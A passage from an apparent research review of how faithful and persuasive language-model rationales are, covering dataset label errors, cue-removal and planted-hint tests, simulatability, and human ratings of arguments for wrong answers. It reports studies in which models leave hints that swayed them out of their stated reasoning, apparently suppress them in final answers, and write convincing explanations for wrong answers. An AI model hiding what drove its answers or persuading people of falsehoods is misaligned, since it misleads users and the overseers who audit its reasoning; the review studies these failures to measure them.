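This could account for the whole difference, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that rationales mention 30% of the important words on a list and 5% of the trivial ones, whether the prediction is right or wrong. Suppose also that one in five contradicting words is important in a clear text, and four in five in a mixed text. Average coverage is then 0.10 for clear texts and 0.25 for mixed ones. If 20% of the right predictions and 80% of the wrong ones concern mixed texts, contradicting coverage averages 0.13 for right predictions and 0.22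 for wrong ones. The difference of 0.09 is about what Patil found on AG News, even though the model in this example writes its rationales the same way in both cases.

### When the dataset is wrong

The "true label" is only the label recorded in the dataset. If that label is wrong and the language model is right, the model's prediction still counts as an error, and a good rationale goes into the average for wrong predictions.

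Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such items in ten widely used datasets, including the 25,000 film reviews of the IMDB test set. They used confident learning, which compares each label with the probabilities from a model not trained on that item. It flagged 1,310 reviews, and five people judged each one. For 725 reviews, or 2.9% of the test set, fewer than three of the five agreed with the recorded label. A majority chose the opposite label for 173 of these, and no answer had a majority for the other 552.

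DeepSeek-R1's error rate on IMDB was about 3.5%, so even a small share of wrong labels matters. If the 173 reviews are typical of the full collection of 50,000, about 0.7% of the labels are the opposite of what most readers would choose. If DeepSeek-R1 sided with those readers every time, about 20% of its recorded errors would be correct answers. The 552 reviews without a majority make up another 2.2% of the test set, and an "error" on one of them may be a fair reading of an ambiguous review.

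The real number of wrong labels may be higher, because the five judges saw only reviews that confident learning had flagged. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared the method with a check of all 40,000 pages in the test set of a document collection. The check found that 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful, while confident learning estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% were wrong, depending on the model it used. Scanned pages may be harder to judge than film reviews, so the gap could be smaller for IMDB.

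Nobody in these studies counted the wrong labels in AG News this way, but there are clearly some. Another group that Wang and colleagues found contained 139 items, mostly labelled Sci/Tech, that the model had mostly called Business. One begins "Intel Posts Higher Profit, Sales", which is close to the chip maker's headline but with the labels reversed. Wang and colleagues thought these items might be mislabelled because they concern businesses and their technology. The group is more than a quarter as large as the full set of the model's 475 errors. *Data Quality Enhancement on the Basis of Diversity with Large Language Models* (2024) also reports many suspicious labels in AG News, and a check of apparent model errors revealed wrong labels in every test set examined.

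Newer benchmarks have the same problem. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found label errors in 6–21% of the items in the datasets it examined. When language models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, they were right over two-thirds of the time. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in about 42% of the items in two sets of logic problems, and correcting them raised leading models' measured accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points.

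The models also make real errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up parts of fifteen benchmarks and, in most of them, attributed more than half of the models' failures to bad labels or questions. The failures that remained included a simple question, which most of the models got wrong, about whether a pen or the coffee it stirred had "got full of ink".

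Wrong dataset labels distort the asymmetry differently depending on which label the words are judged against. Suppose the dataset labels an article about Intel's profits Sci/Tech and DeepSeek-R1 answers Business, citing "profit" and "sales". Those words contradict the dataset's label, so measuring against it makes the asymmetry look larger. Measuring against the model's own label makes the asymmetry look smaller, because the same words support that label.

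### Dismissed words and longer rationales

Patil's matching counts a word even when the rationale dismisses it. This is a serious problem for the interpretation that contradicting words help readers catch errors, because a rationale may mention the best evidence against its answer only to dismiss it. Rationales for difficult texts may contain more of these rebuttals, in which case higher contradicting coverage in errors would partly measure how strongly the rationales argue for the wrong answer. Checking this would require reading a sample of the rationales and recording whether each listed word appears as evidence for the answer, as evidence against it, or as something to explain away.

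Length could also affect coverage, because a longer rationale has more chances to mention any listed word. If rationales for errors tend to be longer, their contradicting coverage would rise, but their supporting coverage should rise too, and on AG News supporting coverage was lower in errors. Length alone therefore can't explain the pattern. Extra length cancels out of Δ*, the combined asymmetry, if it adds the same amount to both kinds of coverage. It might not, since a longer rationale may use the extra space to discuss opposing evidence, so it would be better to compare rationales of similar length.

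### Measuring against both labels

Patil could remove most of the ambiguity by reporting coverage for every error twice, once against the true label and once against the model's label. If contradicting coverage were high against Business, the true label, and low against Sci/Tech, the model's label, the rationale would be a one-sided argument for the error. High coverage against both would suggest that the rationale gives evidence for each side.

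Two separate lists still leave a difficulty, because a word can support both labels. "Microsoft" might favour both Business and Sci/Tech over Sports, but it does little to decide between them. A direct comparison of the two labels solves this:

lean(w) = tf-idf(w, x) × [β(w, ŷ) − β(w, y)]

Here ŷ is the model's label, y is the true label and β is the classifier's weight for a word and a label. A positive lean marks a misleading cue. In the chip maker's headline, "processor" has a lean of +2.70 and "chip" +1.80, while "fall" has −1.55 and "shares" −3.19. The difference also suits logistic regression better than the separate weights do, because only the differences between labels affect the classifier's answer. Adding the same amount to a word's weight for every label leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

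When a prediction is right, ŷ and y are the same and every lean is zero, so comparing right and wrong predictions requires a rival label. One option is to use only stories whose true label is Business and for which the classifier scores Sci/Tech highest among the other labels. An evaluator would pair each story that the model labelled Sci/Tech with one that it labelled Business, matching them on the strength of the words for each label and the length of the rationale. The evaluator would then count the Business words and the Sci/Tech words in each rationale.

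If the rationales for errors contain mostly Sci/Tech words, and those for right answers mostly Business words, the model's rationales support whichever label it chose, and a reader sees mostly evidence for the wrong label when it errs. If the rationales for errors contain plenty of both, they give a reader evidence that could expose the error. If the two groups of rationales contain the same words about equally often, Patil's original difference probably came from the texts.

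Wrong labels would still have to be removed first, and ideally people who haven't seen the model's answers would check them. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 models on seven benchmarks and searched for items on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to give the recorded answer. GPT-5.4, itself a language model, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. A similar search of AG News would give people a short list of labels to recheck.

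Matching also reduces the data, because many errors will have no suitable partner. AG News probably has enough errors, with about 1,090 after random removal. WikiOntology should too, based on the number of errors Patil states, but its confidence intervals are too wide for that number, so Patil probably ran the bootstrap on a much smaller sample. An evaluator would need to know which texts that sample contained before matching.

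## Did the cue named in the rationale cause the wrong prediction?

A developer who wants the language model to stop filing stories like the chip maker's under Sci/Tech might start with its rationale, which cites the chips and the new processor. If those words caused the error, the rationale accurately reports a bad reason and shows the developer what to fix. The developer could then add an instruction that news about a technology company's share price belongs under Business. But the model may have chosen Sci/Tech for another reason, perhaps the order of the labels, and generated the explanation about hardware afterwards. In that case, the new instruction may have no effect, and the actual cause of the error would remain.

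The two rationales can be identical. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call an explanation unsound if it cites something that did not influence the answer, and incomplete if it leaves out something that did. A rationale that cites hardware would be both unsound and incomplete if the choice depended on label order instead.

Both origins seem to be common among errors. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) analyses about 1,300 pieces of reasoning from four language models, which human annotators had marked as faithful or unfaithful. Of the 514 that ended in a wrong answer, the annotators had marked 281 as faithful and 233 (45%) as unfaithful, compared with 14% unfaithful among those that ended in a right answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about judging faithfulness by eye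 applies to these labels.

Automatic checks on the text were poor at identifying unfaithful reasoning when the answer was wrong. None of the algorithmic measures Angdembay and colleagues tried detectably separated faithful errors from unfaithful ones. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to rate each piece of reasoning, did somewhat better. Given one faithful and one unfaithful example, it would rate the unfaithful one as more suspect about 68% of the time when the answers were wrong and 83% when they were right.

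### Removing the cue

The most direct way to find the cause of a particular error is to change the text. The evaluator removes the words that the rationale cites and has the same model label what is left. Sun describes two scores for this kind of test. Comprehensiveness is 1 if the label changes when the most important words are removed, and 0 if it doesn't. Sufficiency is 1 if the label stays the same when only those words remain. Averaging over many texts gives a score for the explanations as a whole.

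Deleting "chip" and "processor" from the headline leaves an incomplete sentence, "Maker's shares fall after court blocks its new". Replacing the words is usually better, but replacements such as "toy" and "doll" might introduce new cues. "Manufacturer's shares fall after court blocks its new product" is about as neutral as a replacement can be. If the model answers Business for this version, the two words probably affected its original prediction.

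The evaluator should also remove the words both separately and together. If only "chip" is removed, "processor" may be enough to keep the label at Sci/Tech, and vice versa. Each word would then look irrelevant even though the pair caused the error. Deletion tests commonly assume that each part of the input contributes independently, but Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that this assumption does not hold for language models.

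Another option is to let the model make the edit. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models label film reviews and pairs of sentences. They then asked each model to change the text just enough to flip its own label, and had it label the edited text from scratch. Model size made a large difference. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), flipped its label in about 4% of cases, while the largest, with 70 billion, did so in 89%.

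In one version of the prompt, the model first had to list the words that had caused its label and then edit only those. The resulting edits usually overlapped more with the evidence that people had marked in the texts, which made them look more sensible, but they weren't a reliably better guide to the model's behaviour. Compared with the plain request, they flipped the label more often in eleven of the twenty combinations of model and task and less often in nine. For the three largest Qwen models, they flipped it less often on both tasks.

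Even when the edit flips the prediction, that is weak evidence that the words the model named caused the original one. In an example from the study, the model turns a "dull, predictable" film into an "engaging, enjoyable" one. Almost any sentiment classifier would change its label after that, whatever had produced the first one. A failed flip is stronger evidence, because the model has changed the words it named and still gives the same answer. A milder edit would avoid adding new praise. For example, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) asks models to black out the single word that matters most for the sentiment.

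### Would any other edit have done the same?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of this kind are unsuitable for rationales from language models. The same model can label the same text differently on different runs, and trivial changes, such as a missing comma, can also change the label. Removing words makes the text unnatural, which may lead the model to refuse the task or rely on what it learned in training. Some models still predict a sentiment when no words expressing one remain.

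Repeated runs deal with the random variation, and control edits deal with much of the sensitivity to wording. An evaluator might get these invented results for the chip maker's headline:

| Version of the headline | Sci/Tech labels in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 80 |
| "Chip" and "processor" replaced | 25 |
| Two other words replaced, averaged over many pairs | 70 |

Replacing the cited words made the label 55 points less common, but replacing any two words would have made it about 10 points less common. The 45-point difference would be strong evidence that the cited words contributed to the error. If the second row had been 65 instead of 25, the drop would have been only 15 points, and the cited words would have mattered hardly more than any others.

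Controls can change the conclusion. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1, the model that Patil studied. Merely paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. When they applied such controls to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. Even with these controls, however, they found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

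They also recommend that control edits change about as many words as the edit being tested, and that evaluators compare probabilities as well as labels. If the probability of Sci/Tech falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the label stays the same, but the cue still had some influence.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built a similar control into a test of sufficiency. They tested highlights computed from the models' internal workings, but the same method would work for words cited in a rationale. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78. With only the highlighted words, "gorgeous" and "seductive", the score is 0.72, and with no text at all it is 0.50. The two words retain (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of what the full text added. The test repeats this with 50 random pairs of words. If the highlighted pair does better than 46 of them,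 its win rate is 92%.

On AG News, the win rates for one kind of highlight ranged from 47.5% to 70.8% across seven models when the test deleted the remaining words. Three of the models were within three points of the roughly 50% expected by chance. So words that an explanation method marks as important can be no more useful to the model than words drawn at random. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable link between a highlight's win rate and its overlap with the evidence that people had marked.

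Their results also depended on the kind of edit. When they replaced the other words with words from other texts instead of deleting them, which kept the input at its normal length, one model's win rate fell from 86% to 43%. Control deletions make the comparison fairer because they are as unnatural as the deletion being tested, but they can't show what the model would do with a normal sentence. An evaluator can be more confident if deletion and replacement give the same result.

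Controls don't remove the problem of background knowledge. If the model learned in training that this company's news belongs under Sci/Tech, it may choose that label with or without the word "processor". But then the rationale's claim about the word is wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, so the test has still exposed an error in the rationale. Patil's word-removal experiment can't show whether the words cited in the AG News rationales caused the predictions, because it removed words chosen with the reference classifier instead.

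### Planting a cause

Nobody knows in advance what will sway the model in an ordinary text, so researchers can add a cause themselves. They ask a question and record the answer, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

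*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that hints such as an answer from a supposed expert could sway models without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

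Young repeated the experiment with 12 models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It also varied by type of hint. It was only 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had previously given the hinted answer, but 79.4% when the hint came from a stolen answer key.

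Acknowledgement rates depend heavily on how a study is designed and scored. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in this study, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. A second way of judging the same cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Users usually see the final answer but not the full reasoning. A keyword search found signs that the model had acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though a brief answer might omit it for more ordinary reasons. Either way, people who read only the visible rationale will often miss a cause that the model stated in its reasoning.

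Some of the answers in these experiments were already wrong without the hint. *CRoS* (2026) therefore uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, which makes it clearer that the hint caused a wrong answer. It also makes the questions open-ended, because a model can easily pick the hinted answer by chance from only four choices.

More recent models still leave hints out of their explanations. Luo and colleagues added remarks such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options" to factual questions. After a correction for answers that would have changed by chance, Qwen3.5-9B named the hint as a reason in 22.5% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and Gemma-4-12B did so in 12.0%. They propose removing from the question everything that isn't given as a reason in the explanation, then asking again. This removes a hidden hint, but it could also remove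 useful evidence. The falling shares in the chip maker's headline aren't given as a reason in the rationale, so the second attempt would lack the best evidence for Business. The model would probably answer Sci/Tech again, with an explanation that now covers everything left in the headline.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short account of a model's computation must omit something. They sampled the reasoning repeatedly to see whether the hint would appear. When the hint was attributed to a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or a visual mark. Their objection is reasonable as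 a point about the model, but a reader normally sees only one rationale.

Hints also differ from most misleading cues, such as a word in a headline, because a hint names the answer outright. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested less direct cues on 15 models. The cues revealed a user's leanings, for instance in politics, either in a plain summary or in raw material such as emails. To rule out opinions the models would have given anyway, the researchers counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to follow the user's leanings when they had to infer those leanings from raw material than when a summary stated them. They were also less likely to do so when the cue came from a tool, such as an email search, than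 when it was in the user's message.

For topic labels, rationales may more often name a word that had no effect than omit one that did, because a rationale for Sci/Tech will naturally mention "processor" whether or not the word affected the prediction. Most planted-hint studies can't detect this because they include only hints that changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every hint it saw would get a perfect score.

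Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, count both faults. They insert a word into a question and record whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the word. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the model switches to "to take credit" once Jordan stays late "secretly", a faithful explanation should mention that word. There are four possible outcomes:

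| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word |
|---|---|---|
| Word changed the answer | Faithful | Leaves out a cause |
| Word did not change the answer | Cites a word that had no effect | Faithful |

The score is the correlation between an inserted word's influence on the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. It was near zero for two models with about 8 billion parameters, so whether an explanation mentioned the word was almost no guide to whether the word had affected the answer. Rewarding the models for mentioning influential words and omitting the others raised the score to as much as 0.664. Models trained only to predict which words would change their answers learned to do so, but still failed to mention those words in their explanations.

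### Predicting the model's next answer

As models get better at resisting planted hints, these tests have fewer cases to work with. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore uses the prediction test mentioned earlier. An observer sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly different question, and predicts the model's answer to the second one, once without the explanation and once with it. The difference is the simulatability gain:

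simulatability gain = prediction accuracy with the rationale − prediction accuracy without it

An observer who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so the paper also divides the gain by the largest possible improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 points and the normalised gain is 9/30, or 30%. A negative value means the rationale made the predictions worse.

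The study covered 18 models and seven sets of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. To keep the altered inputs natural, it used real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Five other language models made the predictions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which is 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible gain. Even a perfect predictor couldn't have achieved all of that gain, because the models didn't always answer the same question the same way. Repeated runs showed that the limit for Qwen3-32B was 77.8% of the possible gain, compared with the 35.6% actually achieved.

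This is good evidence that explanations are informative on average, but weaker evidence that they identify what caused the answer. The study also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. These substitutes produced 88% to 95% of the normalised gain from the model's own explanations, depending on the model family. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could supply, perhaps because different models weigh the same facts in similar ways. The model's own explanations added a small but consistent amount.

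In about 15% of cases for small models and 7% for frontier models, all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. The paper calls these explanations "highly misleading", meaning that they mislead about the model's behaviour, not about the truth. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places. The explanation misled the predictors about what GPT-5.2 would do, although neither choice is a factual error.

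Conversely, someone who reads the hardware rationale for the chip maker's headline might correctly predict that the model will also label a headline about a phone maker's profits Sci/Tech. The rationale would then count as helpful, even if it also convinced the reader that the wrong label was right. A developer would find it useful because it reveals a pattern of errors.

When a model has followed a hidden hint, its explanation can make prediction worse. For questions on which a hint had changed the answer, Luo and colleagues found a normalised gain of −8% for Qwen3.5-9B and −19% for Gemma-4-12B. Only the Gemma figure is clearly below zero. These explanations resemble the one that built up a case for Sci/Tech, since they give reasons that sound relevant and omit the one that mattered.

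People may get less help from explanations than language models do when predicting another model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, though some of that increase could have come from considering the question a second time. Their accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which may be partly chance. Language models doing a similar task improved by about 15 points if they were strong predictors and 30 if they were weak, so testing explanations on models is a poor substitute for testing them on people.

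The participants' notes suggest why confidence and accuracy diverged. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Others gave a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer, and some people abandoned a correct prediction because of it. One participant noted that the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

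## Do rationales make readers believe wrong answers more?

A rationale that gives a poor account of how a model works can still persuade people that the model's answer is right. In most experiments on this, people rated wrong answers higher after reading an argument for them. Some ratings rose by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale and others by about half a point. In one set of trivia questions, the explanation had no detectable effect beyond that of the wrong label itself.

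### An argument for every answer

Palta and colleagues tested people on common-sense questions, which they should hardly need a model's help to answer. They took 50 questions each from Social IQA (SIQA), which covers people in everyday situations, and CommonsenseQA (CQA), which includes questions like where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question, they kept the answer recorded as correct and one wrong answer picked at random. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote a short argument that each answer was plausible and another that it was implausible. The researchers told it to defend the given side whatever the answer, and to be as creative as necessary.

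People rated the 200 answers from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"), with the argument for the answer, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each answer in each version, which makes 3,000 ratings. For the ratings without any argument, the researchers reused 1,000 from an earlier study, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*. The average ratings were:

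| | No argument | For | Against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, SIQA | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Wrong answers, CQA | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |
| Correct answers, SIQA | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Correct answers, CQA | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |

An argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by 0.47 on SIQA and 0.45 on CQA. An argument for a correct answer lowered its rating by 0.26 on SIQA and 0.44 on CQA. The gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers shrank by more than 40%, from 1.76 points to 1.03 on SIQA and from 1.94 to 1.05 on CQA. People still preferred the correct answers on average, and the typical wrong answer stayed below 3, the rating for "plausible".

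Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for a correct answer can make it less believable because of how people interpret conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people expect a speaker to give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. If someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", listeners may conclude that it is only plausible. In one question, a teacher at an upright piano explains a song to her students, and the correct answer is that they are in the "music room". When GPT-4o called this a plausible choice, the answer's average rating fell by a full point. Rationales that call such answers almost certain would test this explanation, because they should not lower the ratings if it is right.

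### Persuaded readers or different raters?

Both changes could also come from a difference between the groups of raters. The people who rated answers without an argument took part in an earlier study, and if the new raters used the ends of the scale less, high ratings would fall and low ones would rise. The gap between ratings of correct and wrong answers was smaller in all three new versions than in the earlier study, even when people read only an argument against the answer. Either reading any kind of argument makes people worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, or the new raters were already worse at it.

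Regression to the mean is a related worry. An answer that five people happened to rate unusually low will probably get a higher rating from the next five, whatever they read. This shouldn't affect the averages in the table much, because the researchers grouped the answers by the datasets' labels and not by their early ratings, so unusually high and low ratings should roughly cancel out.

It does affect another of the study's findings, that the starting rating strongly predicts the change. For wrong answers on SIQA with a favourable argument, the regression works out as:

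predicted change = 0.11 − 0.55 × (starting rating − 3)

A wrong answer with a starting rating of 2 should rise by 0.66, and one with a starting rating of 3 by only 0.11. The figures for CQA are similar, with a rise of 0.16 from a starting rating of 3. Palta and colleagues call this pattern anchoring, but the starting ratings came from different people than the later ones. Chance variation in the starting ratings would produce some of the same pattern even if the arguments had no effect, so we can't tell from these data how much of it is due to persuasion.

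The best evidence for a real effect is the comparison between arguments for and against an answer, which doesn't use the old ratings. Wrong answers scored 0.96 points higher on SIQA, and 0.90 higher on CQA, with an argument for them than with an argument against them. This shows that the content of the argument matters, but not how much of the difference comes from each kind of argument. The old ratings of wrong answers fall almost exactly halfway between the two, as we would expect if both kinds of argument were equally strong and the old baseline was sound. Ratings from a new group who saw no argument would have shown how much each kind contributed.

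The statistical support is also weaker on SIQA than on CQA. A test of whether favourable arguments changed the distribution of ratings gave a p-value of 0.001 on CQA but 0.069 on SIQA, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test seems to combine correct and wrong answers, whose ratings moved in opposite directions, so it may understate the effect.

Some of the answers marked wrong may also be good ones. In the 2024 study, which collected 5,000 ratings on 250 questions, the answer people found most plausible differed from the one marked correct in over 20% of cases. In the newer study, one of the wrong answers is "movie", for what someone enjoyed after taking a seat and watching the curtains draw back. A reader who comes to believe that answer hasn't been badly misled.

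### Both arguments together, and models as raters

When people saw both arguments, the rise in ratings of wrong answers almost vanished on SIQA (+0.05), and on CQA the ratings fell (−0.17). Palta and colleagues write that the two arguments together raise ratings of wrong answers, but people's ratings rose only on SIQA, and only slightly. A drawback of adding the second argument was that ratings of correct answers fell by 0.75 and 0.65. These ratings don't show whether two-sided rationales help people make better decisions.

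The same researchers had 17 language models rate the answers, for another 13,600 ratings. The models rated every answer both with and without an argument, so the comparison doesn't depend on an older study. An argument for a wrong answer raised the ratings from eight OpenAI models by 0.88 on SIQA and 1.03 on CQA, and those from nine other models by 0.82 and 0.92. These increases are about twice those among people. The researchers separated the two groups because GPT-4o had written the arguments, and models may favour their own writing.

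Unlike people, the models also raised their ratings of correct answers, by between 0.25 and 0.42. They were instructed to take the argument into account, which may explain some of the rise. But they also accepted strained arguments that people rejected. One question asks what Quinn will want to do after moving to a new house, and the wrong answer is "reload his things". GPT-4o argued that this could mean rearranging the furniture. People lowered their rating by 1.2 points, while both groups of models raised theirs by 1. A developer who uses models in place of human readers would probably overestimate how much a rationale like this persuades people.

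### Asking the same people twice

A year before that study, Ajwani and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. They distinguish this from unfaithfulness, which can also affect explanations of right answers. Each person in their study rated a wrong answer before and after reading the explanation, so they didn't have to compare old raters with new ones.

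The researchers started with 500 commonsense questions and chose a "second-best" answer to each, one they considered only slightly worse than the correct one. The language models then had to defend this answer and reject the others. Three people rated how convincing each answer was, choosing 1, 3 or 5.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | 0.57 |
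| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 | 0.10 |

All three rises are statistically significant, but the last two are very small. The table is weak evidence that GPT-4 wrote better arguments than the other two models, even though its rise was by far the largest. The first column should be about the same in every row, because the raters hadn't yet seen an explanation and the wrong answers were apparently the same. Instead, the GPT-4 group started 0.70 to 0.78 points lower than the others, a bigger difference than any of the rises, and also finished lowest. Perhaps these raters were stricter, or their ratings had more room to rise.

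People who rate the same answer twice may change their rating because they have thought again or because they assume the researchers expect it. Ajwani and colleagues had no group that rated the answers twice without an explanation, or with an empty one, though they suggest testing an empty explanation in a further study. They also report that their raters agreed poorly with one another.

Three other language models repeated the ratings. Vicuna's average rating rose from 1.64 to 3.01 after it read the explanations, WizardLM's rose from 3.35 to 3.70, and Mixtral's didn't change significantly. However, each model's average "after" rating is the same to two decimal places whichever model wrote the explanations. That is hardly possible if the raters read three different sets of text, so the table may contain an error. None of the three rating models' scores correlated significantly with people's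 ratings of the same items.

### What was in the persuasive explanations

These explanations of commonsense answers often used selective evidence, and 79–90% of them presented the wrong answer as better than its rivals. Such comparisons may be especially effective. In Palta and colleagues' ratings, arguments against correct answers produced by far the biggest changes, lowering those answers' ratings by 1.4 points on SIQA and 1.1 on CQA. A rationale that defends Sci/Tech and also dismisses Business might persuade readers mostly by dismissing Business.

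Reframing the question was the most common technique on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and appeared in 92–95% of those explanations. In one example, the first sentence describes two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles into water from a dirt path, and the second describes two boys throwing pebbles into water. The second clearly follows from the first. GPT-4 had to justify the label "neutral", meaning that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor conflicts with it. Its explanation was that the second sentence leaves out the clothes and the path. That is true, but it addresses whether the second sentence is complete instead of whether it follows from the first.

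There is no matching count for explanations of correct answers, but Ajwani and colleagues expect them to contain the same techniques. Good explanations also leave things out and compare the options, so a high count alone doesn't mean that something is wrong.

The researchers used a puzzle to test whether models need good reasoning to write such explanations. The puzzle was a diagram with several paths from a starting point, each leading through a series of steps to a different answer. The model had to find the path to an alternative answer, much as someone defending a wrong answer has to find a chain of reasons leading to it. When the steps had random names, the success rate dropped to zero for every model except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 failed nearly half the time with six paths of six steps.

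Ajwani and colleagues conclude that something besides logical reasoning, such as word choice, may help make the explanations convincing. That seems plausible, but the puzzle is only a loose analogy. Tracing random symbols through a diagram is very different from writing a few sentences about everyday life, and a model could be bad at the first and good at the second.

### Separating the explanation from the label

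In both of these studies, people rated an answer as a possibility, without seeing a label chosen by a model. A group at the MIT Media Lab and other universities included such labels in experiments on news headlines.

The first, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing as honest*, had 128 people judge whether 14 headlines were true. They then saw an explanation, written by GPT-3, which argued either for the truth or for the opposite, and judged again. The researchers scored how close each judgement came to the truth:

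| | Before | After an honest explanation | After a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |
| False headlines | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |

It made no detectable difference whether people thought the explanation came from a human fact-checker or an AI system. Every explanation came with a verdict, though, so being told that the headline was true might account for the entire fall from 62.7% to 25.8%.

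The next experiment, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), added a group that saw only the system's verdicts. About half of the 589 participants were in this group, and the rest saw verdicts with explanations. Each person rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), before and after seeing the system's feedback. For false headlines, the researchers report that a wrong verdict raised belief by 0.71 points and that an explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the explanation accounts for about 30% of the total change and the verdict for the rest.

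This comes close to the definition of amplification given at the start, but the 0.32 may be too high. It comes from a regression on whether the headline was true, whether there was an explanation and whether the feedback was deceptive. In a regression like that, the figure for deceptive feedback is normally a comparison with honest feedback, not with the person's first rating. An earlier version of the paper, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, supports this reading. It reports that accuracy fell by 14 percentage points from the first rating after deceptive explanations. That is only about 0.56 points on a scale from 1 to 5, much less than the combined figures of 1.03 and 2.44. The 0.32 would then be the difference between two effects:

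0.32 = (effect of adding an explanation to a wrong verdict) − (effect of adding an explanation to a right verdict)

Only the first effect is amplification. If honest explanations lowered belief in false headlines by 0.10, for example, the amplification would be 0.22.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. This doesn't necessarily mean deceptive explanations are more persuasive, because someone who already leans towards the truth has further to move when the feedback is wrong. In the first experiment, people's initial ratings were slightly closer to the correct end of the scale, which would give deceptive explanations a small advantage.

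### When the explanation added little

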